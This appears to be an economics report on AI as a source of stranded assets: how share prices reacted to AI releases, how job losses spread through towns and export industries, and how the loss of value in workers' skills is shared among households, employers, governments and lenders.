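AI can raise profit at one firm by cutting its costs and reduce profit at another by cutting its sales. For example, two companies might each have annual sales of $100 million and a profit of $10 million. The first spends $50 million on staff whose work is exposed to AI. If AI does a tenth of that work for $1 million instead of $5 million, the company's profit rises by 40%. Customers of the second company use AI to replace a tenth of what they buy from it, so it loses $10 million in sales and, if it cannot cut its costs at once, all of its profit. A workforce exposure score would identify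 the first company but could easily miss the second.

### Newer evidence from AI use

Investors have continued to react to new AI models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use. Their usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. In the five trading days around a release by a leading developer, the companies whose shares moved most with AI use outperformed those whose shares moved least by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, the gap was 0.9%, which is only weakly statistically significant. The data begin in 2024 and come disproportionately from software developers, so both the period and the users may be unusual.

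Investors' views of which work is at risk also seem to differ from the standard exposure scores. Companies that employ many people in persuasion, instruction and other interactive work tended to gain as AI use grew, while companies with a lot of analytical work did worse. Borri and colleagues used share prices to infer differences between occupations, and the standard scores explain less than 2% of those differences.

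*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, a follow-up by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), connects share prices to hiring. It covers 1,784 listed companies and 34.8 million job advertisements, and counts only agent use, in which an AI model calls on other software to act, such as running code or editing a file. Companies whose shares tended to do better than others when agent use grew went on to advertise fewer jobs. After the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, a company whose shares were one standard deviation more sensitive to agent use had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The effect was concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised pay did not fall, which matches the payroll evidence for young workers.

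This looks like the ChatGPT result, with investors again favouring companies that can manage with fewer recruits. But each sensitivity estimate uses only 26 weeks of share prices, so the estimates are noisy. The effect was also largest in health care and close to zero in technology companies, which would be odd if coding agents were the main cause.

### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to homework help, including a large library of worked answers. In May 2023 it admitted that free access to ChatGPT was hurting its subscriber growth (MarketMinute, 2026), and its shares fell by more than 40% (*Boardwalk Empire*, 2024). The library's answers were as correct as before, but students could now get answers elsewhere for free. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a drop in visitors from Google.

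ChatGPT had been public for five months before the admission, and anyone could have tested it on homework questions. Investors quickly rewarded companies for possible savings on labour, but they apparently needed the company's own report before marking down its product in full. A two-week event study in 2022 would have missed most of the loss.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has suffered a similar decline. It received 986 new questions in September 2026, and Malo and colleagues put the fall since 2022 at 99.1%. AI finished a decline that had begun years before ChatGPT. Chegg and Stack Overflow both offered answers to questions that many people had already asked, and chatbots probably replace that kind of content most easily.

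### The software falls of 2026

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that creates spreadsheets, writes reports and organises files on a user's computer. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* links the release to renewed fears that AI would disrupt the software industry. On 30 January Anthropic added eleven plug-ins for particular kinds of office work, such as law, sales and data analysis.

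Shares in companies that sell to those professions fell hardest. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost 18% on 3 February, and RELX and Wolters Kluwer also had double-digit falls. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell for six straight days, losing $830 billion in value. By 10 February the total loss since 28 January was about $1 trillion, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the selling reached legal, IT, consulting and logistics companies.

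Some of the selling had little to do with any product. On 22 February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI agents had replaced much white-collar work and consumer spending had collapsed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributes that week's market dip partly to this account. By 23 February one index of software companies had lost a quarter of its value since Cowork's release, though it then recovered slightly as Anthropic announced partnerships. Lenders were also exposed, as UBS estimates that AI could disrupt 25% to 35% of the private credit market.

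There is less event-study evidence on this episode than on ChatGPT, but it suggests that investors focused on firms' products. A 2026 study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, cited by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the plug-ins. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* reports that Prometeia, a financial research firm, sees the same change of mood across services, from optimism about productivity to worry about disruption. The most likely reason is that investors saw the 2022 chatbot as a tool for employees and the 2026 agent as a substitute for the software employees used.

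### Did prices fall too far?

The price falls clearly came before the losses. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, wrote during the selloff that it was too early to see revenue erosion. Whether they were too large depends on what investors had to believe. A company that may become obsolete with probability λ each year is worth *E*/(*r* + λ), as in the earlier example. If investors previously saw no such risk, a fall of a fraction *f* in the share price implies

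$$\lambda = \frac{r f}{1 - f}$$

At a discount rate of 8%, the falls of 2023 and 2026 imply the following.

| | Fall | Implied yearly chance of obsolescence | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, one day | 18% | 1.8% | 57 years |
| S&P software index, from the start of 2026 | 20% | 2.0% | 50 years |
| Adobe, from the start of 2026 | 32% | 3.8% | 27 years |
| Chegg, 2023 | 40% | 5.3% | 19 years |
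| HubSpot, from the start of 2026 | 57% | 10.6% | 9 years |

The index figure comes from the asset manager CCLA (2026), and the Adobe and HubSpot figures come from Tunguz. The formula assumes that profits stay flat until they vanish, but the price of software shares usually reflects years of expected growth. If investors expected profits to grow 4% a year forever and now expect 3%, the same 8% discount rate also gives a 20% fall. Neither belief is extreme, so the fall in the index could easily have been reasonable. HubSpot's fall implies that investors are much more confident the company will decline.

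The stronger argument that investors overreacted is that they did not distinguish much between companies. Bernstein's *Software's Big Sell-Off* says investors priced in disruption as if it were universal and immediate, though Bernstein manages money for clients who own shares and has an interest in calming them. According to Tunguz, revenue growth predicted a software company's returns in 2026 better than its profits or size did. Shares of companies growing faster than 20% a year rose, while shares of slower-growing ones fell. If investors had judged each product's exposure to AI carefully, growth alone should not have explained so much of the difference in returns. A Deutsche Bank note quoted in Fortune offers a third reading, in which the selloff corrected expectations that had been too optimistic before Cowork existed.

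Most fossil fuel investors, by contrast, carried on as before when Carbon Tracker warned about unburnable reserves in 2011. The loss it predicted depended on governments keeping promises about the 2030s and 2040s, whereas anyone could try Cowork the day it was released. Fossil fuel shares do respond to news about the transition, as Barnett's study shows, but falls in their price have been a poor guide to stranding. BP and Shell shares collapsed in 2020, when both companies took large write-downs, but had recovered most of the loss by 2022, when oil prices rose.

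Established firms rarely remake themselves around a new technology. *Transition dynamics of electricity asset-owning firms* (Pichler, 2024) followed more than 8,400 power companies that ran mainly on fossil fuels and found that fewer than 3% had shifted mostly to renewables. Only one, the Finnish utility Oy Turku Energia, had switched entirely. Software companies should find it easier to adapt, because they can add an AI model to a product without building new plants. Still, the power companies' record gives investors some reason to doubt any incumbent that promises to reinvent itself.

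### When the AI investment is the stranded asset

Companies that build AI can also lose value to newer AI. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in 2026, shares fell 35.1% in its rival Zhipu AI, which had until then offered the highest-scoring downloadable model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also run large AI laboratories, did not suffer significant losses. Those companies have shops, games, phones and hundreds of millions of customers to fall back on. Other important news came out in the same days, so the 35.1% is not a clean estimate of Kimi K3's effect.

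Chips and data centres can also lose value early, although a fall in a developer's share price does not by itself strand them. Suppose a company buys $6 billion of chips and depreciates them evenly over six years. After two years their book value is $4 billion. If demand is lower than expected, or cheaper models need fewer chips, and the chips' future earnings are worth only $2.5 billion, then $1.5 billion is stranded, even if the chips are in constant use.

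The effect of such a loss on workers depends on its cause. If chips lose value because employers find little use for AI, the skills that AI threatened keep more of their value. But if chips lose value because a cheaper model does the same work with fewer of them, AI becomes more affordable to every employer, and the skills lose value too.

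## What happens to regions that depend on exposed work?

When a large local employer needs fewer people, workers whose jobs AI cannot do also lose income. A hairdresser has almost no exposure to AI, but if many of her customers worked at an insurance office that has cut half its staff, she will earn less and the value of her human capital will fall. A region can therefore lose much more than its exposed workers do.

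### From one employer to a whole town

In a hypothetical town with 40,000 jobs, an insurer's claims office employs 4,000 people at $60,000 a year, and the other 36,000 jobs pay $45,000 on average, so the town earns $1.86 billion a year. If the insurer automates half its claims work with AI and cuts 2,000 jobs, the town loses $120 million in annual pay. If half of the laid-off workers then fill local vacancies at $45,000, they recover $45 million of that, leaving a net loss of $75 million, or 4% of the town's pay.

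Local services lose next, because those households spend less in the town. Suppose 30 cents of every dollar that residents earn becomes another resident's pay. The first loss *L* then causes a smaller second loss, which causes a third, and the total is

$$\text{Total loss} = \frac{L}{1 - s}$$

where *s* is the 30 cents. The $75 million becomes about $107 million, or 5.8% of the town's pay. The extra $32 million comes out of the earnings of hairdressers, builders and waiters.

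Property values fall along with incomes. The insurer gives up a floor of its building, and some families sell their homes while few buyers are moving in. Local governments rely heavily on property and sales taxes, so they collect less and must cut services or raise tax rates. Either choice makes the town less attractive to new employers.

In standard economic models, when a region loses jobs, people leave until the remaining workers are scarce enough for pay to recover. Falling house prices can keep people from leaving. A family that owes $280,000 on a house that has fallen in value from $300,000 to $255,000 cannot sell it without finding another $25,000 to repay the loan. Cheap housing also gives people a reason to stay even when the jobs are poor.

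Those who leave are often the people with the best prospects elsewhere, and their departure lowers the returns for those who stay. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that workers in densely populated areas can change jobs at lower cost. As the local labour market thins, redeployability falls for everyone in it. A bookkeeper who keeps her job may still have less human capital than before, because the job she could fall back on now pays less or has gone.

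### Towns that lost factories to Chinese imports

The best evidence on these steps comes from American towns that lost factory work to Chinese imports after 2000. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares commuting zones whose industries faced a lot of new Chinese competition with zones whose industries faced little. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Chinese competition levelled off in 2010, which left almost a decade of data on whether the hardest-hit places recovered.

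By 2019, the regions exposed to Chinese competition still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower income per head. That competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, over half of the total fall. Other employers did little to make up for the loss. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, 86% of the net loss of factory jobs appeared as a fall in the overall employment rate. Shoppers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, but even with a generous estimate of that gain, average real income fell in a substantial fraction of regions.

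A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed workers as well as places by linking individual employment records to census data from 2000 to 2019. It used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese supply from changes in American demand. The table shows the effect on a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. The job rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

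| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

The loss of manufacturing jobs by 2019 amounts to one factory worker in seven. The last two rows show that the exposed zones had gained jobs overall, yet a smaller share of their adults were working, because their working-age population grew faster than the number of jobs, by about 5% over the period.

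Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs account for almost all of the recovery in employment, and former factory workers for very little. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and local medical services, industries that pay relatively little for a given worker's skills. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to end up out of work or in lower-paid jobs, and less likely to have found work in another zone. Outcomes were worst for workers without a degree and for those who had earned the least to begin with.

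Judged by the number of jobs alone, the town appeared to have recovered by 2019. Similarly, many of the women displaced as telephone operators did not find other work, although the next generation did. Measuring stranded human capital requires tracking the original workers, because a region's total number of jobs can hide what happened to them.

Other researchers, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that import competition up to 2007 reduced local tax revenue and public services and raised the share of children living in poverty. Growing up in poverty could lower the human capital of people who never worked in a factory.

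Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the decline in coal jobs since the 1980s had effects on coal regions similar in kind to those of Chinese competition, though not in size. Migration may be an exception. An earlier study of the rise and fall of American coal production found that less-educated workers moved in response, whereas few of the displaced factory workers did. Perhaps mining booms had attracted people with weaker ties to the area, who could leave again when the work ended.

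### Where the exposed jobs are

Earlier automation mostly affected routine work, much of it in smaller and less-educated towns. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* estimates that generative AI reverses this pattern. It weights OpenAI's ratings of how far AI could change each occupation's tasks by local employment in that occupation. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, 43% of workers could see AI change at least half their tasks. The share is 31% in Las Vegas, where more people work in hotels and casinos.

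Exposure differs less between places than the reversal suggests, averaging 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones. Unlike coal, which only some counties have, office work exists in every county.

The figures also don't measure what happens to workers who lose their jobs. To measure that, Manning and colleagues built an index of each occupation's adaptive capacity, based on workers' savings, their age, the population density where they work, and how well their skills transfer to occupations expected to grow. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of the workforce, are in occupations with both high exposure and low capacity. Most are clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% are women.

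The second group is distributed differently from exposure as a whole. It makes up 2.4% to 6.9% of jobs in American metropolitan areas, and the highest shares are in small places with a university or a state government, such as Laramie in Wyoming, Stillwater in Oklahoma and Frankfort in Kentucky. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, told Route Fifty (*Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds*, 2026) that administrative and clerical work is a large part of what a university or a state government does.

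These towns depend on one employer, a university or a state government, which gets much of its income from outside the town. AI that handles its paperwork does not reduce demand for degrees or driving licences. The employer can therefore shrink its office staff over many years by not replacing people who leave. A private company that runs a claims office among many other sites has less reason to cut jobs gradually.

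### A score for five cities

Most estimates of exposure ask whether AI can help with separate tasks. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, tried to measure how far AI agents could take over whole jobs, including the coordination between tasks. They scored 236 occupations in finance, law, healthcare, sales and administration for the San Francisco Bay Area, Seattle, Austin, Boston and New York. The score for an occupation is

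$$\text{Score} = \sum_{t} w_t \times CAP_t \times COV_t \times V$$

Here *w* is the importance of task *t* in the job, *CAP* is how well AI can do it, *COV* is how much of it an agent can finish without handing it to a person, and *V* is how far employers in that city have adopted such agents. All four lie between 0 and 1. *COV* starts at 1 and falls when the official task description contains certain words, for example by 25% for "negotiate" and by 40% for words that imply physical presence. If AI's ability at a negotiating task is 0.6 and adoption is 0.84, the task contributes 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, or 0.38, times its importance.

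A score of 0.35 counts as moderate risk and 0.65 as high. The table shows the results by city. The adoption figures and the scores outside the Bay Area come from putting Gupta and Kumar's numbers into their formula.

| | Adoption, 2027 | Credit analysts' score, 2027 | Occupations at 0.35 or above, 2027 | The same, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.84 | 0.43 | 70.8% | 93.2% |
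| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0% | 60.2% |
| New York | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0% | 2.5% |

A credit analyst has the same tasks in every city, so her score varies only with the adoption figure, which Gupta and Kumar chose to fit their view of each city. Her score in Seattle is just under the threshold, so a moderate difference in adoption produces a jump from 0% to 70.8%. The gap of two to three years between the Bay Area and Seattle is mostly assumed rather than observed.

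The speed of adoption is also uncertain. The assumed rate for the Bay Area is about six times the rate that fits the trend in job advertisements. At a rate slower than assumed but still well above that trend, only 2.5% of occupations there would cross the threshold by 2027, while 87.3% would at a rate faster than assumed.

The score also does not forecast job losses, because it leaves out demand for the work, pay, and whether employers would cut staff or take on more business. Judges tie for the highest score, but Gupta and Kumar accept that constitutional protections make displacing judges a different matter. No occupation reaches the high-risk level in any city, even by 2030. The percentages count occupations, not workers, so they don't show which city depends most on exposed work.

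Gupta and Kumar's adjustment for remote work is more useful for studying regions. More than half of American workers in business and finance did some of their work from home in 2024. When Gupta and Kumar accounted for people whose employers are in other cities, the average score for finance in 2027 fell by 16.8% in the Bay Area and rose by 9.2% in New York. A town can therefore lose income because of a decision at a distant head office, even if no local employer has adopted AI.

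### Large cities and single-industry towns

In the invented town, the 2,000 lost jobs were 5% of the total. In a city with a million jobs they would be 0.2%, and most of those workers could find ordinary vacancies within months. A large city also has more kinds of employers, so a worker has a better chance of finding one that values some of her old skills.

Silicon Valley's computer hardware industry faced heavy Chinese competition after 2000, but the area's high-wage jobs outside manufacturing grew so unusually fast that *Places versus people* leaves it out of its estimates. Boston recovered through medical research after losing its factories, and Pittsburgh recovered through healthcare, robotics and software after losing its steel mills. But such recoveries seem to be the exception, even among large cities. Philadelphia struggled after its industry collapsed, and across American metropolitan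 areas, growth in healthcare jobs fell far short of offsetting the effect of factory losses on employment rates.

AI weakens the advantage of size, because a large city's employers may all cut the same kinds of work. If AI removed one in ten of the exposed jobs in San Jose, the city would lose 4.3% of its jobs, almost as large a share as the town lost when the claims office halved its staff. The industries that helped Boston and Pittsburgh recover also consist largely of knowledge work. San Jose's workers would probably cope better than the town's clerks with a loss of the same size, because they have more savings and more transferable skills, but the city would still need a new industry.

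### Call centres and software services in Asia

Some countries depend on exposed work more than any American city does. The Philippines earns around two-thirds of its services exports from call centres, back offices and IT services, according to the Asian Development Bank, cited in Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM sector must adapt to AI* (2026). The bank says the industry employs almost one million people, many of them in regional hubs outside Manila, though other counts are nearly twice as high. About 75% of the industry's clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank report covered in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Two-thirds of the country's exporters of digital services said they were using AI, but only a quarter had seen any change in the structure of their jobs.

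The effect on employment depends on how much more work clients buy when each call becomes cheaper. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents and AI lets each of them handle 50% more calls. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs only 667 agents. It keeps all 1,000 only if lower prices bring in 50% more calls, perhaps from American firms that used to answer their own phones. In both cases, agents lose work if clients let AI take the calls directly.

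The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds mixed evidence on how AI affects outsourcing. Some studies conclude that AI increases it by making workers abroad more productive, and others find no measurable effect. On one large freelance platform, though, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the steepest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace.

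Job listings in South Asia fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace. The fall was larger at local subsidiaries of multinational companies than at firms that sell only domestically. Multinationals can move automated work back to their home countries more easily, and local firms have been slower to adopt AI. As in the American payroll data, the effect in India fell mostly on entry-level jobs.

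The country as a whole has less at stake than these industries do. The Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, because so many people farm, trade or work with their hands. But office services have provided many of the best new jobs. In Kenya, for example, IT, finance and professional services had only 2% of jobs but produced 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. If a Filipino call-centre agent loses her job, the next-best local work may pay a fraction as much, so more of her human capital would be stranded than an American agent's. Students in Cebu or Bangalore who learned English or programming to join these industries would also lose part of the value of that training. Lower earnings in these industries would also weaken the currency, because the country uses the dollars they bring in to pay for imports.

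### Where the comparison with coal breaks down

A university town that loses clerical jobs keeps offices, fibre connections and roads that suit many kinds of work, whereas a closed mine has few other uses. These assets help the town only if other employers want to use them. If AI reduces office employment in most industries, the town's empty offices will compete with empty offices everywhere else, and their value may fall as far as that of specialised buildings.

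Many workers in exposed jobs are more mobile than miners or factory workers. They are more likely to have degrees, and less-educated Americans have historically tended to stay in depressed areas. About 56% of workers in business and finance can already work from home some of the time, so some could change employers without moving. Only 25% of office and administrative staff can do so, which puts clerks in college towns and state capitals in a position closer to that of coal miners than programmers in San Jose are. If the most mobile workers leave an office city, they protect the value of their own human capital but reduce the value of their neighbours'.

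The third difference could make AI worse for these regions than the collapse of coal was. A miner could move to a place where employers were hiring, because most of the economy was unaffected. AI will affect almost every region at about the same time, though at different speeds. Manning and colleagues warn that their index may be misleading in such a case, because it relies on evidence from isolated job losses.

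The same problem limits how well the China studies apply to AI. They compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they leave out any loss that every place shares. If AI cut the pay of office workers by a tenth in every American city, a study built this way would find almost no effect. The estimates from factory towns are a reasonable guide to how much worse a town with many clerks might do than a town with few, but not to how much both would lose.

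A loss that every region shares at least brings a national response. A central bank can cut interest rates when the whole country is short of work, but it cannot set a lower rate for one region.

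## Who bears the losses, and could they spread through credit?

The people closest to a stranded asset rarely bear the whole loss. Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) showed this for oil and gas in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*. In their scenario, investors who had expected current climate policies to continue come to believe the net-zero promises of the European Union and East Asia. Producers would sell less oil and gas at lower prices, and the present value of their lost profits over fifteen years would be about $1.4 trillion.

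They then traced this loss through ownership records covering 1.8 million companies, from 43,439 oil and gas sites to the companies that operate them, then to those companies' shareholders, and finally to governments and individuals. OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, contain 39% of the loss at the first stage but bear 55.5% at the last. Governments end up with 34% and private individuals with more than half, partly through pension funds. Losses at 239 companies exceed their equity by another $129 billion in total, so their creditors would be exposed.

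Only lost profits are passed on in this way. The lost revenue that would have paid wages and suppliers is on average four times as large as the lost profits, and it matters most at the first stage, in the places where people work. Some of those workers would find other jobs, so their final loss would be smaller than that figure. Nobody has traced that final loss or the losses on skills that AI makes less valuable.

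### Who has a claim on a skill

A skill belongs only to the worker who has it, but her family, her landlord or bank, and the tax office also depend on the income it brings. No register lists the people and institutions that depend on a skill, whereas an oil field and the companies that own it have registered owners.

For the 45-year-old earning $60,000 in the earlier example, a permanent 25% pay cut reduces her human capital by about $223,000. If taxes take 30 cents of every dollar, the government bears $67,000 of that loss through lower tax revenue, and her household bears $156,000.

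Her employer might bear some of the loss by keeping her pay up when her work is worth less. Luigi Guiso, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found in *Insurance within the Firm* (2005) that Italian firms shielded their workers' pay almost completely from temporary setbacks, but only partly from permanent ones. Employers therefore insure workers least against losses like a permanent fall in the value of a skill.

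Households also pass some of the loss on by spending less. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite Danish research in which, after a job loss, families cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. Savings covered about half of the rest.

A lender loses nothing as long as the borrower keeps up her payments. If she defaults, the lender takes on part of a loss that has already happened, so adding the lender's loss to hers would count the same money twice. Semieniuk and colleagues face a similar problem with shares. When they add up the losses at every financial institution along the chain of ownership, they get as much as $681 billion, which they treat as an upper bound.

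### Why nobody sells insurance against obsolescence

People insure their houses, though their careers are usually worth more. Life and disability insurance protect earnings against death and illness, but hardly anyone can buy insurance against a fall in the value of a skill.

These losses are hard to insure mainly because many workers suffer them at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 translators for $223,000 each, and each has a 1% chance a year of suffering the loss. An annual premium of $2,230 per translator covers the expected claims. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year. But if one AI model makes all the translators' skills less valuable at once, the insurer owes $223 million, which is a hundred years of premiums. Insuring many different occupations helps only if AI affects them at different times.

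Buyers also know more about their own risk than the insurer does. A paralegal whose firm is testing an AI system is more likely to want a policy than one whose firm isn't, and once she has it she has less reason to retrain. If her pay fell, the insurer would have to work out whether the cause was AI or her move to an easier job.

The economist Robert Shiller suggested a way round some of these problems in *The New Financial Order* (2003). His "livelihood insurance" would pay out when average income in an occupation fell, whatever happened to the individual policyholder, so policyholders would keep their incentive to retrain. But an average can hide large losses. Accounting clerks' average pay rose while many left the occupation, and the policy would have paid nothing to those who left. Governments can at least stop the highest-risk buyers from driving out the others by making cover compulsory,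 which is one reason most insurance against lost pay is public.

### Do shares hedge a career?

If AI moves income from workers to companies, a worker can protect herself by owning shares. *The Returns on Human Capital* (2008), by Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, offers some support for this. Share prices swing widely while people's total spending changes little, so in a model where people spend according to their total wealth, the value of human capital must tend to fall when shares rise. This is an inference from the model, since nobody observes the price of human capital directly.

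Over longer periods, the evidence points the other way. Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein argued in 2007 that pay and dividends grow together over decades, so a young worker's human capital behaves rather like a share. On their view, she already has plenty of exposure to the stock market before she buys any shares. AI could weaken that link if it lowers the portion of income that goes to workers. Shares would then be a better hedge than they have been.

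Who bears the losses also depends on which companies gain. In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (2024), Nicolae Gârleanu and Stavros Panageas consider growth that comes from new firms displacing old ones. Shareholders in existing companies can lose from such growth, and they can hedge against it only with a stake in the new firms, often through venture capital and similar funds. Anthropic and OpenAI grew for years as private companies, so an ordinary index fund could own them only indirectly, through listed investors such as Amazon and Microsoft.

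| If AI... | Exposed skills | Broad share fund | Is the worker protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuts costs and firms keep the savings | Fall | Rises | Yes, in proportion to her shares |
| cuts costs and competition lowers prices | Fall | Little change | Only by cheaper goods |
| lets private firms displace listed ones | Fall | Falls | No |
| disappoints | Hold their value | Falls | Her pay makes up for the shares |

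Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) notes that a few technology and AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in American share prices. People are therefore exposed to AI risk through their portfolios as well as their human capital, and the post raises the possibility that the two exposures will partly offset each other. They would do so in the cases in the first and last rows.

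The hedge helps few people, because most workers own few shares. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, including through retirement accounts, and those families' median holding was $52,000. If the 45-year-old's household held $52,000 in shares, their value would have to quadruple to make up its $156,000 loss. A household with $1 million in shares would need a rise of about 16% to cover the same loss.

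Young workers have the most human capital to protect and usually the least money to invest, and they have reason to invest it cautiously. Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, in *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, find that the possibility of a rare, large loss of human capital, such as through disability or long-term unemployment, lowers the share of risky investments that people should hold early in their careers, even though most will never suffer such a loss. *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles* similarly attributes young people's caution to high unemployment risk, frequent job changes and uncertain career paths. A Cambridge working paper from August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, extends this research to AI.

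People can also hedge by avoiding the risky skill, but only if they have not yet trained. In the model in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026), people choose their training without knowing how AI will affect it. This uncertainty alone lowers employment by up to 7% in the occupations whose future is least clear.

### Who can absorb a loss

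Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity ranks 356 occupations, giving equal weight to savings, age, transferable skills and the local labour market. If an occupation scores 14, its typical worker is better placed to adapt than 14% of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
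| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

Across all occupations, exposure to AI and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.5, so many of the workers most exposed are also among the best able to cope with losing their jobs. Savings explain much of this correlation, because highly exposed occupations tend to pay well.

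But savings do more to help a household meet its expenses than to help a worker recover her career. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance worth two months' pay let people search for longer but did not get them noticeably better wages. High earners also have more to lose. A 45-year-old software developer on $150,000 who permanently lost a quarter of her pay would lose about $558,000 of human capital, and a year's pay in savings would cover little more than a quarter of that loss. Studies also disagree on whether better-educated workers lose more. One American study found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their earnings and high-school dropouts lost 3%, while a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

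Clerical workers make up most of the vulnerable group in both versions, but the group's size is less certain. The working paper counts 6.1 million workers, while another version, by Manning and Aguirre for a book on the economics of transformative AI, covers 300 occupations and counts 3.3 million.

Losses can also reach people whose own jobs AI cannot do. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks who move into child care. If enough of them did, pay and prospects in child care could worsen, and part of the clerks' loss would fall on the people already working there.

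### Older workers and beginners

Older workers lose the value of skills they have built up, and they have the most trouble finding other work. Manning and Aguirre cite American data in which displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new jobs than those aged 35 to 44. Another study found older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger ones. Older workers are also less likely to retrain, relocate or change occupation.

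They also have fewer years of earnings left to lose. A 60-year-old on $60,000 who never works again before 65 loses about $275,000 in present value at a 3% discount rate. A 30-year-old on the same salary whose pay falls by a quarter until she is 65 loses about $322,000, even though she keeps working throughout. The 60-year-old may still be worse off, because she may not have enough savings to live on.

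People entering an occupation may lose the chance to acquire its skills. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing junior tasks and later become managers. Cheaper technology takes away some of the tasks that beginners learn from, but it also helps managers create new ones. A firm that automates ignores the effect on learning because workers could take the skills to another employer, and a single worker cannot accept a pay cut large enough to change the firm's decision.

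If learning on the job matters enough, the same technology at the same price can lead to either of two outcomes. In one, firms automate little, junior pay is low, and people learn quickly. In the other, firms automate a lot, the juniors who remain earn more, and people learn slowly. A beginner is better off over her lifetime in the first, despite the lower starting pay. When the technology gets cheaper, learning speeds up in the first case and slows in the second, where it may eventually stop because no junior work is left. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a "human-capital trap".

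Profits are about the same in both outcomes, so workers bear almost all the losses from the worse one. Shareholders would have little reason to object to that outcome, and owning shares would not hedge a beginner against the loss from skills she failed to learn.

The model does not show which of the two outcomes the United States is heading for. Hiring of young people has fallen while older workers' jobs have held steady. This fits the harmful effect of automation, but it could also be an early stage of a transition in which new junior work has yet to appear. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment that supports one step in the argument. In it, people randomly assigned to use AI picked up fewer of the skills they would need later.

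### Loans that depend on a skill

Most household lending relies on borrowers' future pay. When a skill loses value, lenders share the loss if borrowers can no longer repay and any collateral does not cover the debt.

A student loan is the most direct case because it pays for the skill itself and has no collateral. The federal government makes most American student loans, and they are hard to discharge in bankruptcy, so the graduate bears the loss unless the repayment rules shift it. If her payments are 10% of her income and she earns $7,800 a year less than expected (13% of $60,000), she pays $780 a year less. If the government forgives the balance after twenty years, taxpayers bear up to $15,600 of her loss.

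In *What Went Wrong with Federal Student Loans?* (2024), Adam Looney and Constantine Yannelis trace past repayment problems largely to looser rules that let weak colleges enrol many more students with loans. Those students often dropped out or took courses that proved to have little value. AI could cause repayment problems for a different group, such as computing graduates of good universities, whose loans had looked safe.

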